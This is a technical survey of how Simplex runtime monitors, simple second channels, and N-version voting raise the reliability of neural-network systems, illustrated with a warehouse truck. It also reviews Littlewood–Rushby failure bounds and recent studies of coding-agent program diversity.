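Jäger and colleagues finally let a neural network drive the robot around an urban test track, with a look-ahead of twelve periods. In three runs, the safe controllers intervened briefly about once per run, and the robot was never more than 0.41 metres off its path. The network evidently drove well, so these runs tested the safe controllers much less severely than the injected faults did.

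### When the monitor doesn't know about the danger

The main objection to Simplex is that the monitor can only react to dangers that appear in its data. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who is missing from the system's description of the scene. All later reasoning may be formally correct given that description but still wrong about what is on the road.

The objection is decisive if the truck's monitor gets its distances from the neural network. Like the certificate monitor, the truck's monitor then gives no warning when the network misses a person, so just as many people go undetected as before. Simplex would protect people from bad steering decisions, but the truck's main problem is failing to detect people.

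The monitor could switch whenever the network's uncertainty is high. Crenshaw did something similar in a laboratory where a camera system located model cars that sometimes collided. After she applied Simplex to the camera system, it reported the cars correctly at least 99 percent of the time, and cars stopped when their locations were not well known. This is a clear improvement, but an error rate of up to 1 percent would be far too high for the truck. A network can also be wrong when its uncertainty is low, and Zheng and colleagues warn against treating uncertainty estimates as safety guarantees.

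### Checking for obstacles with geometry

A better reply is to give the monitor its own, simpler way of detecting obstacles. Perception Simplex, which Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) describe and extend in *Synergistic Simplex*, uses a lidar and a conventional algorithm that groups its distance measurements into objects. The algorithm doesn't identify the objects, so engineers can work out when it is certain to detect one. An obstacle at distance x must have a height y of at least

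y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm.

Suppose that k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 metres for the truck's lidar. The check is then certain to detect a crouching worker 0.8 metres tall from up to 35 metres away, even if the neural network was never trained on a picture of anyone crouching. It is certain to detect someone lying on the floor, 0.25 metres high, only within 7.5 metres. That is enough on a dry floor, where the truck has to switch at 5.4 metres, but not on an oily one, where it has to switch at 9.4 metres, so the truck would have to slow to 3.5 metres per second on oil.

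Perception Simplex can only stop the vehicle completely, and it may do so for a harmless obstacle in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex reduces these stops by letting the safety layer use the neural network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores anything further away.

Designers normally don't let a safety layer use information from the network it is checking. Bansal and colleagues prove that it can safely do so if the information is correct and neither feeds into the network's obstacle detection nor depends on it. Lane boundaries can meet the second condition, but preprocessed camera images used by the obstacle detector can't, because a fault in the preprocessing could disable both the detector and the check.

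Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that Synergistic Simplex gives weaker protection than Perception Simplex if the lane boundaries are wrong as well. Suppose the network misses a parked car and misplaces the lane boundary, so the car appears to be in the next lane. Perception Simplex would brake, but Synergistic Simplex would only release the throttle. The researchers argue that a vehicle with wrong lane boundaries is in danger anyway.

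Their condition also concerns only the flow of information and doesn't make the two errors statistically independent. In their experiment, one driving model detected both the obstacles and the lanes from the same camera and lidar data. Low sun or a dirty lens could spoil both outputs at once.

The experiment took place in CARLA, a driving simulator. The researchers made the driving model ignore an obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road. They ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the vehicle's lane and ten times with it in the next lane.

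| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Both safety layers prevented every collision, and the lane boundaries removed most of the unnecessary stops. With either layer, the vehicle never completed a route that had an obstacle in its lane, because the simulation ended when the vehicle stopped. In a separate simulator, the safety layer sent the obstacle's position to the planning software, which could then plan a way around it. The vehicle then completed 29 of 39 routes. Nobody has yet tested the lane boundaries and this position sharing in one vehicle.

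Ten runs without a collision would only support a claim that the chance of a collision is at most 26 percent per obstacle, so the case for safety depends on the proof. The proof assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away, but people in a warehouse walk towards trucks. The truck needs 2.35 seconds to stop on a dry floor after the last safe check. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 3.5 metres in that time, so the monitor would have to switch at 8.9 metres instead of 5.4. A check for things that stick up from the floor would also miss the edge of a loading dock.

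### Cars with two driving systems

Carmakers have started to sell vehicles that pair a learned driving system with a conventional one. NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, presented in January 2026, includes an end-to-end model, a neural network that turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. A conventional driving stack runs alongside it and, according to NVIDIA, adds redundancy and keeps the model within safe limits.

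A conventional stack divides driving into steps, such as finding other vehicles, predicting their movements and planning a path. Engineers can test each step and add explicit rules, for example about minimum distances. The stack is therefore easier to check than an end-to-end model, but far more complicated than a rule that applies the brakes. It also usually relies on neural networks to find other road users, so the stack and the end-to-end model may miss the same pedestrian.

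The independent evidence concerns the car as a whole. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, gave the CLA five stars and named it the best performer of 2025. Its tests cover crash protection and functions such as emergency braking, but they don't measure how often the conventional stack corrects the end-to-end model on ordinary roads. The driver must also supervise the system at all times, so even an excellent accident record would partly reflect the driver's corrections. To judge the pairing, a designer would need to know how often the conventional stack intervened, how often it failed to intervene when it should have, and how often it intervened unnecessarily.

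### When stopping is dangerous

The truck's safe controller can be very simple because a stopped truck is in a safe state, but other systems have to keep working. Nesti and colleagues tested this case with a pole balanced on a rotating arm. The pole falls if the controller stops. Their safe controller multiplies the errors in the angles and speeds of the arm and the pole by fixed numbers. The monitor combines the same quantities into an index that is 0 when the system is balanced and 1 at the estimated limit of what the safe controller can recover from. The safe controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network when it falls to 0.1. When the researchers pushed the pole hard, the safe controller restored its balance and the network resumed control.

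The controller had to issue a new command every 4 milliseconds, and a round trip to the network took up to 3.98 milliseconds. Because time and computing power were so limited, the monitor used the current state instead of predicting the next one, which breaks the rule of allowing for one decision period. The researchers relied on the true recoverable set being larger than their estimate, and the missing prediction never caused a failure in their experiments. They advise designers of such systems to take the missing prediction into account.

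Zheng and colleagues suggest hovering or aborting the mission as a drone's safe response. But a drone can hover only while its battery lasts, so the safe controller also needs a way to land. An artificial pancreas, which Phan and colleagues used as another test case, can't simply switch itself off, because too little insulin can harm a patient, as can too much.

A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may be hit from behind. Pulling over is safer, but to do that the safe controller must locate the lanes and find a gap in the traffic. It then needs much of the information that only the learned system provides, and it is no longer simple. A designer can avoid part of this problem by restricting where the AI may operate. If a drone flies only over ground where it can land, and always keeps enough charge to land, its safe controller only needs to descend.

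## Calculating how much a simple second channel adds

A simple check beside a complex component can act as a second channel, with its own complete path from sensing to safety action. If the truck's camera network misses 1 person in 1,000 and the second channel also fails once in 1,000 demands, both would fail together once in a million demands if their failures were independent. They may not be, because some demands are hard for almost any design.

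Measuring how strongly the failures of two channels are linked seems to be as hard as measuring the reliability of the whole system. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) avoids this problem for pairs in which one channel is so simple that it may have no design faults.

### The bound and its proof

Let pA be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let pB be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that its design makes it fail on at least one possible demand. A perfect channel never fails, however long it operates. If either channel can bring the system to a safe state, then

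P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pA × pB

The proof has four steps:

1. On any demand, A either works or fails, and B is either perfect or imperfect. That makes four combinations.
2. If A works, the system is safe. If A fails and B is perfect, B makes the system safe. The system can therefore fail only when A fails and B is imperfect.
3. An imperfect B may still work on most demands. The proof ignores this and assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so the system's probability of failure is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
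4. These two events are independent, so their joint probability is pA × pB.

Step 4 would be wrong if both events were failures on a demand, but it is right here because B's imperfection doesn't depend on the demand. Once its engineers have finished it, B either has a design fault or doesn't, whether the demand is easy or hard. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) compares the two events to drawing balls from two urns. One urn contains every demand the system could meet, and the other contains every program B's developers could have produced. Drawing a faulty program from one doesn't make drawing a hard demand from the other more likely. Failures of two fallible channels would instead depend on a single draw, because both channels receive the same demand.

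### Sizewell B

The idea grew out of the difficulty of assessing Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Its primary protection system runs on about 100,000 lines of software, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages its redundant parts. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so the requirement was at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands. According to *Sizewell B* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the nuclear inspectorate would not let the operator use the software without an acceptable safety case.

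The secondary protection system is hard-wired, does much less than the primary system and needs no software. Either system can shut the reactor down. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the secondary system's simplicity might have supported a claim that it had no design faults. Regulators might have accepted that claim with a stated probability, though hardly as a certainty. If that probability had been 99 percent, the bound for the pair would have been 1 in 100,000.

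Reactor designers still use this arrangement. In the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor, the hard-wired system even has a higher safety class than the main protection system. ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, sees strong potential for this design to keep the two systems independent.

### The truck with a scanner stop

The truck's designer can add a laser scanner that measures distances in one flat plane, 20 centimetres above the floor. A simple rule applies the brakes if anything in that plane is within stopping distance. The camera network misses 1 person in 1,000. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the scanner stop has a design fault, the bound is

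1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

which is exactly the truck's target. The designer has gained the missing factor of a hundred without improving the network.

However, nobody would observe a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. There is a 99 percent chance that the scanner stop is perfect and design faults never defeat both channels. There is a 1 percent chance that it has a fault that all twenty trucks share, and between them they may then fail to stop for as many as one person a day. The average is the same as for a system that fails randomly once in 100,000 demands. But with 365,000 encounters a year, the randomly failing system has a 97 percent chance of at least one failure in the first year, while the trucks with the scanner have at most a 1 percent chance.

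### Hardware faults

The designer has to count hardware faults separately from design faults, because the scanner can break even if the design is perfect. Both channels use the truck's brakes, so the second channel can't compensate for brake failure, and the brakes keep their earlier allowance of 1 failure per million demands. A fault in the camera or its computer now matters only if the scanner stop fails too. If the truck stops whenever the scanner reports a fault or sends no data, only undetected scanner faults remain dangerous.

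These silent faults may be most common in the same conditions as the network's misses. *A conservative bound for the probability of failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2014) calculates the worst case for a pair like Sizewell B's, with software in only one channel. It groups demands so that the hardware is equally likely to fail on every demand in a group. It assumes that all the software's failures occur in the groups where the other channel's hardware is most likely to fail. In the paper's example, multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities gives about one-eleventh of this worst case.

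For the truck, suppose 1 percent of demands occur in dusty aisles. The scanner silently fails on 1 in 1,000 demands there and on 1 in 100,000 elsewhere, or about 1 in 50,000 on average. Multiplying that average by the network's miss rate gives 1 joint failure in 50 million demands. But if all the network's misses happen in dusty aisles, the joint failure rate is 1 in a million.

The brakes and the scanner's hardware then account for 2 of the 10 failures that the target allows per million demands. That leaves 8 for design faults, so the chance of a fault in the scanner stop must be no more than 1 in 125.

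### When assessors doubt both numbers

The proof assumes that pA and pB are known, but assessors can only estimate them, and their doubts about the two values may be linked. For example, if the network fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the task, an assessor may also start to doubt the scanner stop.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that such links come only from faults common to both channels, such as a mistaken requirement. They collect these in a third parameter, C, and assume that both channels always fail if a common fault exists:

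P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates of pA and pB when there is no common fault. The paper's example uses the same numbers as the truck, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 100,000 for C. The result is 2 in 100,000, twice the truck's limit. Improving either channel would not be enough, because C alone already equals that limit.

The designer therefore has to justify a much smaller C. For the truck, that means checking everything the two channels share, such as the assumed braking distance. Littlewood and Rushby think a value as low as 1 in 10 million could be plausible, but they prefer the more cautious 1 in 100,000, which is also the recommended limit for common-cause claims in UK civil nuclear systems. Zhao and colleagues cite a much stronger claim, 1 in a billion, for the combined safety systems of the UK EPR, another reactor.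 ONR reports that the designers had to justify revised figures, for the systems separately and in combination, before safety-related construction could start.

*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives a rule that does not require an estimate of C. The assessor multiplies the claims and adds the doubts. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent confident that the network misses at most 1 person in 1,000, and 95 percent confident that the scanner stop's chance of imperfection is at most 1 in 100. The assessor can then be at least 90 percent confident that the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. The product of the two numbers can exceed 1 in 100,000 only if at least one of them exceeds its own limit, and the chance of that is at most 5 + 5 percent, however closely the doubts are linked.

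A confidence of 90 percent doesn't limit how bad the other 10 percent could be. If the assessor can't rule anything out, the worst-case average is about 1 failure in 20 demands, because there may be a 5 percent chance that both channels are useless. If the assessor is certain that the network misses no more than 1 person in 100 and that the scanner stop's chance of imperfection is no more than 1 in 10, the worst-case average falls to about 6 in 100,000, which is still six times the target. This drop shows that evidence that rules out very bad values can help more than evidence that slightly improves the likely ones.

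### Where a figure of 1 in 100 could come from

The calculation depends on the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby would base this estimate on a formal specification that captures the safety property, a proof that the program meets the specification, and tests without a failure. They consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but concede that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. If an assessor finds even one fault, the estimate no longer holds and the whole channel has to be replaced.

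Ordinary development does not come close to 1 in 100. In an experiment that Zhao and colleagues use for some of their illustrations, only 6 of 27 separately written versions of a program passed extensive testing without a failure. The truck's braking rule is much simpler than most programs. Engineers can prove it correct or test it on every possible distance reading, so most of the remaining doubt concerns the specification, the timing and the equipment the rule runs on.

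Tests without failures are surprisingly weak evidence of perfection, because a program that fails once in a billion demands will pass them too. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose that the simple channel need only be "quasi-perfect", meaning that its probability of failure is at most a tiny number ε. If pB is now the probability that it is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

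The table shows one of their illustrations. The assessor starts with 95 percent confidence that the chance of perfection is at least 90 percent, and ε is 1 in a million.

| Tests without a failure | Chance of not being perfect, at most | Chance of not being quasi-perfect, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 2.8% | 0.0001% |

Testing beyond 100,000 demands adds nothing to the claim of perfection, but it greatly strengthens the claim of quasi-perfection once the number of tests is well above 1/ε. An ε of 1 in a million would use only a tenth of the truck's allowance. Ten million tests of the braking rule would take about 15 minutes at the speed Ashmore reports for a 32-core machine. The scanner readings would have to be as varied as those in a real warehouse, but distances in one plane are much easier to simulate than pictures.

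A reviewer of the paper doubted that assessors who couldn't state their beliefs in full would be more willing to supply a few numbers from them, given the legal consequences of a mistake. Zhao and colleagues reply that supplying the numbers is still difficult but considerably easier than stating beliefs in full, and that an assessor who can't supply even these numbers should refuse to make the claim.

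### A person outside the scanner's plane

Suppose a worker sits on the edge of a low shelf with both feet up. The scanner's plane passes underneath, so the truck doesn't brake. The program did what its specification required, but the specification was wrong. Littlewood and Rushby define perfection by the critical safety property, which here is to stop for people, not by the detailed requirements. By that definition, the scanner stop is certainly imperfect. The formula then gives 1/1,000 × 1, so the second channel doesn't reduce the calculated probability of failure.

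The designer could restrict the claim to people who cross the plane and count everyone else separately. If 1 person in 2,000 is outside the plane and the network misses 1 in 50 of them, this group alone accounts for 1 failure in 100,000 demands, which is the whole allowance. A second scanner at a different height would help, and so would keeping people off the shelves.

Littlewood and Rushby point out that a monitored property matches the real danger better on some demands than on others, so engineers have to measure the match as a reliability. They recommend taking the property from the safety case instead of the software requirements, which are a common source of faults.

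### Needless stops

If either channel can stop the truck, either can also stop it for no reason. Engineers call this a failure of commission, while failing to act when necessary is a failure of omission. Littlewood and Rushby include both in a formula for a monitor that watches a continuously operating component:

Risk per hour ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + FA × P₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + FB × P₂)

- c₁ is the cost of an undetected failure and c₂ the cost of a needless intervention.
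- FA is the component's failure rate, and P₁ is the probability that the monitor's design can overlook a failure.
- P₂ is the probability that the monitor's design can cause needless interventions, and FB is how often it causes them if so.
- M₁ and M₂ are the rates at which shared parts, such as a common sensor, cause each kind of failure.

For omissions, the monitor only has to catch the component's occasional failures, so a P₁ of 1 in 1,000 already reduces the risk greatly. But the monitor itself causes needless interventions, so if their consequences are serious, P₂ may have to be as low as 1 in a million, unless tests show that FB is small.

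The truck can't achieve a low P₂, because a rule that brakes for anything solid will brake for pallets. On a warehouse floor, the accidents that a second sensor prevents probably outweigh its needless stops, but in an aircraft a needless intervention can be as dangerous as a missed one. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had reset the data system because the aircraft was rolling faster than 40 degrees per second, a rate the monitor's designers had considered implausible.

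Needless interventions also give people a reason to disable the monitor. In 2005, an Airbus A340 lost power in two of its four engines although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. They would instead have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem earlier and probably caused few false alarms.

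Warehouse workers who are behind schedule may switch off a scanner that keeps stopping the trucks. If the scanner is off 1 percent of the time, about 15 minutes a day, the network works alone for 1 percent of demands and misses 1 in 1,000 people. That adds 1 failure per 100,000 demands, the same amount that the 1 in 100 chance of a design fault adds. The true figure could be higher, because workers are most tempted to switch the scanner off in crowded aisles. A designer can reduce the temptation by making the truck slow down before it stops and by keeping pallets out of its path. The designer can also make the truck crawl whenever the scanner is off.

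### Whether a learned monitor can be possibly perfect

If the designer replaced the scanner stop with a second neural network that looks for people, the bound would be useless. That network would almost certainly miss somebody eventually, so its probability of imperfection is practically 1. Littlewood and Povyakalo state that none of their results apply when both channels are too complex for anyone to claim they might be perfect.

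An assessor could in principle give a learned component some probability of perfection. For a small network like those in ACAS Xu, this would require engineers to have proved the safety property, and the assessor would have to allow for the gaps that such proofs leave. The assessor can't do the same for a network that interprets pictures, because nobody can write its safety property as a formula.

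Quasi-perfection doesn't help much either. Showing that a picture-based monitor meets an ε of 1 in a million would require millions of varied, correctly labelled encounters without a single miss, and the count would restart after each retraining. Aviation guidelines suggest that a function needing the highest level of assurance can combine a monitor at that level with an operational channel two levels lower. In that arrangement, a learned monitor would need the strongest evidence of any part, even though such evidence is hardest to obtain for it.

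A designer who still wants two learned channels has to make a claim about how their failures are related. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* proposes that assessors state how confident they are that two channels fail together no more often than independent ones would. Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and an assessor is 99 percent confident in that claim. If the claim is wrong, the channels might always fail together, so the overall probability of failure is at most about 1.1 in 100,000. That is nearly as good as the truck with its scanner stop, but the assessor would need strong evidence that the two learned channels rarely share weaknesses.

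## Adding redundant versions and voting between them

A designer who can't find a simple second channel can build several complex versions of a component and take a majority vote on their outputs. When the versions are programs that separate teams wrote from the same specification, engineers call this N-version programming. Chen and Avizienis proposed it in 1978 as the software counterpart of redundant hardware. If three versions fail independently, each with a small probability p, the probability that the majority is wrong is about 3p², because any of the three pairs could fail together. For example, if p is 1 in 1,000, the majority is wrong about 3 times in a million.

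### Identical copies and the loss of Ariane 5

Identical copies protect well against broken hardware. According to *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025), the Space Shuttle had four flight-control computers that ran in step and could outvote one whose output differed, and a fifth, independent computer as a backup.

Running identical copies of a program does not protect against a design fault, because every copy has it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that a program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault. Given that input, all the copies produce the same wrong output, so voting between them does not detect the error.

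The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, had two identical units for measuring its movement, one active and one on standby. Both ran software from the Ariane 4, which converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format with a maximum value of 32,767. The Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than the Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that maximum. The standby unit shut itself down, and the active unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after launch. The failed calculation served no purpose after lift-off. Turning it off then would have saved the rocket, but a third identical unit would have failed in the same way.

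### Why separately written versions fail together

Separate teams rarely write the same program, but they can still have trouble with the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect mathematically in 1985. For each input x, they consider the probability θ(x) that a program from a given development process fails on it. Hard inputs have a high θ and easy ones a low θ. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions from two different processes, A and B, each with its own θ:

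P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

Here pA and pB are the average failure probabilities. The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one process tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. If both versions come from the same process, the covariance is the variance of θ, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard.

The truck's network misses 1 standing person in 2,000 and 1 crouching person in 50. As before, 2.5 percent of people crouch. The designer could add either a second network built by the same process or one trained mainly on pictures of people crouching.

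| Misses per million people of each kind | Standing | Crouching | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 500 | 20,000 | 988 |
| Second network, same process | 500 | 20,000 | 988 |
| Second network, different training | 1,000 | 500 | 988 |
| Original and same-process network both miss | 0.25 | 400 | 10.2 |
| Original and differently trained network both miss | 0.5 | 10 | 0.74 |

All three networks are equally reliable overall. If their misses were independent, either pair would have 0.98 joint misses per million. The same-process pair has ten times as many, nearly all involving crouching people, and exceeds the truck's whole allowance of 10 per million. The other pair has slightly fewer joint misses than independence would predict.

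The example assumes that, among people of the same kind, one network's misses are independent of the other's. But some crouching people are also in shadow or behind a pallet, which makes them hard for both networks to detect, so both would miss the same person more often than in the example.

The rule for combining the outputs matters too. These figures are for a truck that brakes when either network reports a person. If it had three networks from the original process and braked only when at least two reported someone, it would miss about 30 people per million, three times as many as if it had two of those networks and braked when either did. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) finds the same factor of up to three between three versions that take a majority vote and a pair that goes to a safe state whenever its members disagree. Majority voting is more useful when a system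 has to keep working, as an aircraft's flight controls do, or when needless stops are dangerous.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that versions fail independently in 1986. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for the same task without communicating. The program had to read a set of radar points, check 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each student's version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

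Six programs passed every test, but the others failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with more than 99 percent confidence. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, especially in the geometry.

Critics objected that students are not professional developers. Bishop notes that the results nevertheless agreed with Eckhardt and Lee's theory. His own doubt is about the task, whose specification combines many conditions with a logical OR, so the output is true if any one of them is true. A program that gets one condition wrong still gives the right output as long as another is true. The mistake shows only when all the others are false, which happens on the same inputs for every version, so versions with unrelated mistakes fail at the same time.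 Bishop says this effect alone can raise the rate of joint failures ten- or a hundredfold, so the task may be close to a worst case.

Other experiments had better results, though none that Bishop describes justifies assuming that versions fail independently. In a NASA experiment with 20 programs for inertial guidance, three versions voting together failed on average a quarter as often as a single version. In a later flight-control experiment, they failed about a thirteenth as often. The later teams had a better specification and received every correction to it, and their programs had to pass much tougher acceptance tests, so fewer shared faults survived.

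The specification is a common source of these faults. In one project, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote software for a simple reactor protection system. The researchers compared the finished programs and found that every remaining fault came from an omission or ambiguity in the specification. Voting can't correct a mistake in a specification that every team follows.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

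*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents instead of students. In a coding agent, a language model writes, runs and corrects programs. The 69 attempts covered five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of them passed the 200 acceptance tests.

Over the next million tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115.36 expected if the programs had failed independently. The researchers then formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and calculated how each group would have performed under majority voting.

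| | Single programs | Voting triples |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failures per million tests | 387.44 | 130.99 |
| Share with no observed failure | 56.25% | 68.48% |
| Most failures in any one | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting therefore removed about two-thirds of the failures. But if the versions had failed independently, the triples would have failed at a rate of about 3p², or 0.5 per million with p at 387.44 per million. They failed nearly 300 times as often as that.

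Although the theory failed, voting could still help because the failures came from two very different sources. The worst program alone contributes 218 to the single-program mean of 387. It mostly failed on inputs that other programs handled correctly, so two other programs could outvote it. Another 18 programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, and the published totals almost exactly match the totals expected if all 18 failed on the same 419 inputs. In that case, a random program has a 37.5 percent chance of having this weakness, which contributes about 157 failures to the single-program mean. A random triple has a 31.3 percent chance of containing at least two such programs, which gives 131 failures, the mean for triples. Voting removed nearly all the worst program's failures, but only about a sixth of the shared ones.

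Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. Two of the conditions require the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points are nearly in a line, the first circle is much larger than the second.

Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The results do show that voting protects against choosing one exceptionally bad program, but more testing would have protected much better against the shared mistake. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92 percent chance of passing 200 random tests, but only a 1.5 percent chance of passing 10,000. The researchers could check answers against a reference program. A team without one can run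 several versions on the same inputs and investigate every disagreement, so extra versions can be valuable in testing even if only one goes into use.

The choice of agent also mattered. All 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex passed every test, although nobody could have relied on that beforehand. The experiment covers only one task, with a specification from the 1980s, and may not represent modern software.

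### Two larger studies and their disagreement about language

Two studies from July 2026 used other tasks. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models attempt 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. They counted a remaining program, or group of programs, as reliable on a problem if it passed every test.

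Average reliability was 0.88 for single programs, 0.90 for three with majority voting and 0.91 for five. Five versions achieved only 44 percent of the improvement that would have been possible if they had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, this share fell to 24 percent. The best pairing of models, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS, the best single model, reached 0.98 without voting.

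The researchers also inspected about 650 partly correct programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of these seemingly diverse failures had the same cause. The task depended on how values were arranged on a grid, but the programs used only overall quantities such as the size of the grid.

*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) covers only three tasks, but with thousands of programs for each. The programs came from 14 language models and from people who wrote theirs before such models were common. The study compared single programs with pairs that fail only if both programs fail, dividing the failure probability of a single program, p, by that of a pair. If failures are independent, this ratio is 1/p.

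On one task, p was 1 in 20,000, so independent failures would give a ratio of 20,000. Random pairs of generated programs reached 4,790, while pairs of one C++ and one Java program reached 44,378, better than independence. Nogueira and colleagues found that mixing languages helped much less. Groups of three programs in a single language achieved 37 percent of the possible improvement, and mixed groups achieved 44 percent.

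The two studies measure different things. Almeida and colleagues reached a low value of p by discarding the least reliable programs until the average was low enough. This leaves few faulty programs, so a single fault can determine the ratio, as the researchers acknowledge. On another task, with p at 1 in 10,000, generated C++ and Java pairs reached a ratio of only 349, compared with 10,000 if failures were independent. Ron and colleagues also found that changing the language gave little protection. Of the 146 pairs they could compare, where programs in different languages had both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Translating a program into a second language is therefore unlikely to add much protection.

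Pairing a human-written program with one generated by a language model looked more promising. On one task, with p at 1 in 100,000, these mixed pairs had a ratio of 407, compared with 212 for two human programs and 119 for two generated ones. Independent failures would have given a ratio of 100,000, so even the mixed pairs shared most of their weaknesses. The human programs were several years old, and many programmers now write code with the help of the same models.

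Voting can reduce reliability if most versions share a fault. On the task of factorising factorials, only 523 of the 4,244 usable programs from commercial models (12 percent) passed every test. At that rate, three programs chosen at random would include at least two correct ones only about 4 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that the models had trouble with requirements such as the exact output format.

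### Ensembles and object detectors

Designers also combine learned models into an ensemble. Its members may differ in architecture, training data or random starting values. deVadoss and Artzt propose using Byzantine fault tolerance, a method from distributed computing that lets a system reach agreement even if some members fail in arbitrary ways. It needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones, so a system of four can tolerate one.

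In one of their examples, four of a car's five modules identify an object as a plastic bag and the fifth identifies it as a person, so the car drives on, which is the right decision only if the four are right. The guarantee holds as long as no more than f modules are wrong, but the difficulty models suggest that a confusing picture will often mislead several at once. If the car can stop safely, it makes more sense for it to brake when even one module reports a person.

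Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how often detectors were wrong about the same objects in a driving simulator, counting both missed objects and reports of objects that weren't there. A single detector, YOLOv8n, was wrong about 19.4 percent of objects on average. With a second camera view for the same detector, both results were wrong for 15.5 percent, and with five views all were wrong for 9.7 percent. Adding one detector with a different architecture instead of more views lowered the figure to 9.6 percent, and using five different detectors lowered it to 4.4 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the extra cameras because the researchers scored them on the objects visible from the central one.

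Combining detectors with similar architectures helped less. Two detectors from the YOLO family were both wrong on 15.6 percent of objects, compared with 7.1 percent for the best pair, FCOS and SSD, which work quite differently from each other.

A low rate of shared errors did not guarantee a better result after voting. Nagao and Machida scored each combination by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects, locates them more accurately and raises fewer false alarms. The best single detector scored 0.588, while the best of the 35 possible groups of three scored 0.571 by majority voting. One group of four reached 0.609 with a rule that required only two votes, but adding a fifth detector lowered the score to 0.559. Because this score combines misses and false alarms, the truck's designer should count missed people separately.

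### Errors that language models share

Language models from different companies may have learned from much of the same public text and code. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that this undermines the common practice of having a separate organisation check software to ensure independence. Two organisations can have different managers and budgets and still license the same model. He cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs generated by nine models. At least 62 percent of the programs had security vulnerabilities, and the mistakes were broadly the same across all nine models.

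It is unclear whether better models will share fewer errors. According to Ghanem, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. But Nogueira and colleagues found that, on contest problems, stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, though repeated attempts by one strong model still failed in similar ways. The two studies used different tasks and different measures of overlap, so designers can't use either result to predict how a particular pair of models will behave.

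### Which differences helped most

The studies measure shared failures in different ways, so their figures are comparable only within a row of this table.

| What differed | Measure | Same or similar | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector architecture (Nagao and Machida) | Objects both detectors got wrong | 15.6% | 7.1% |
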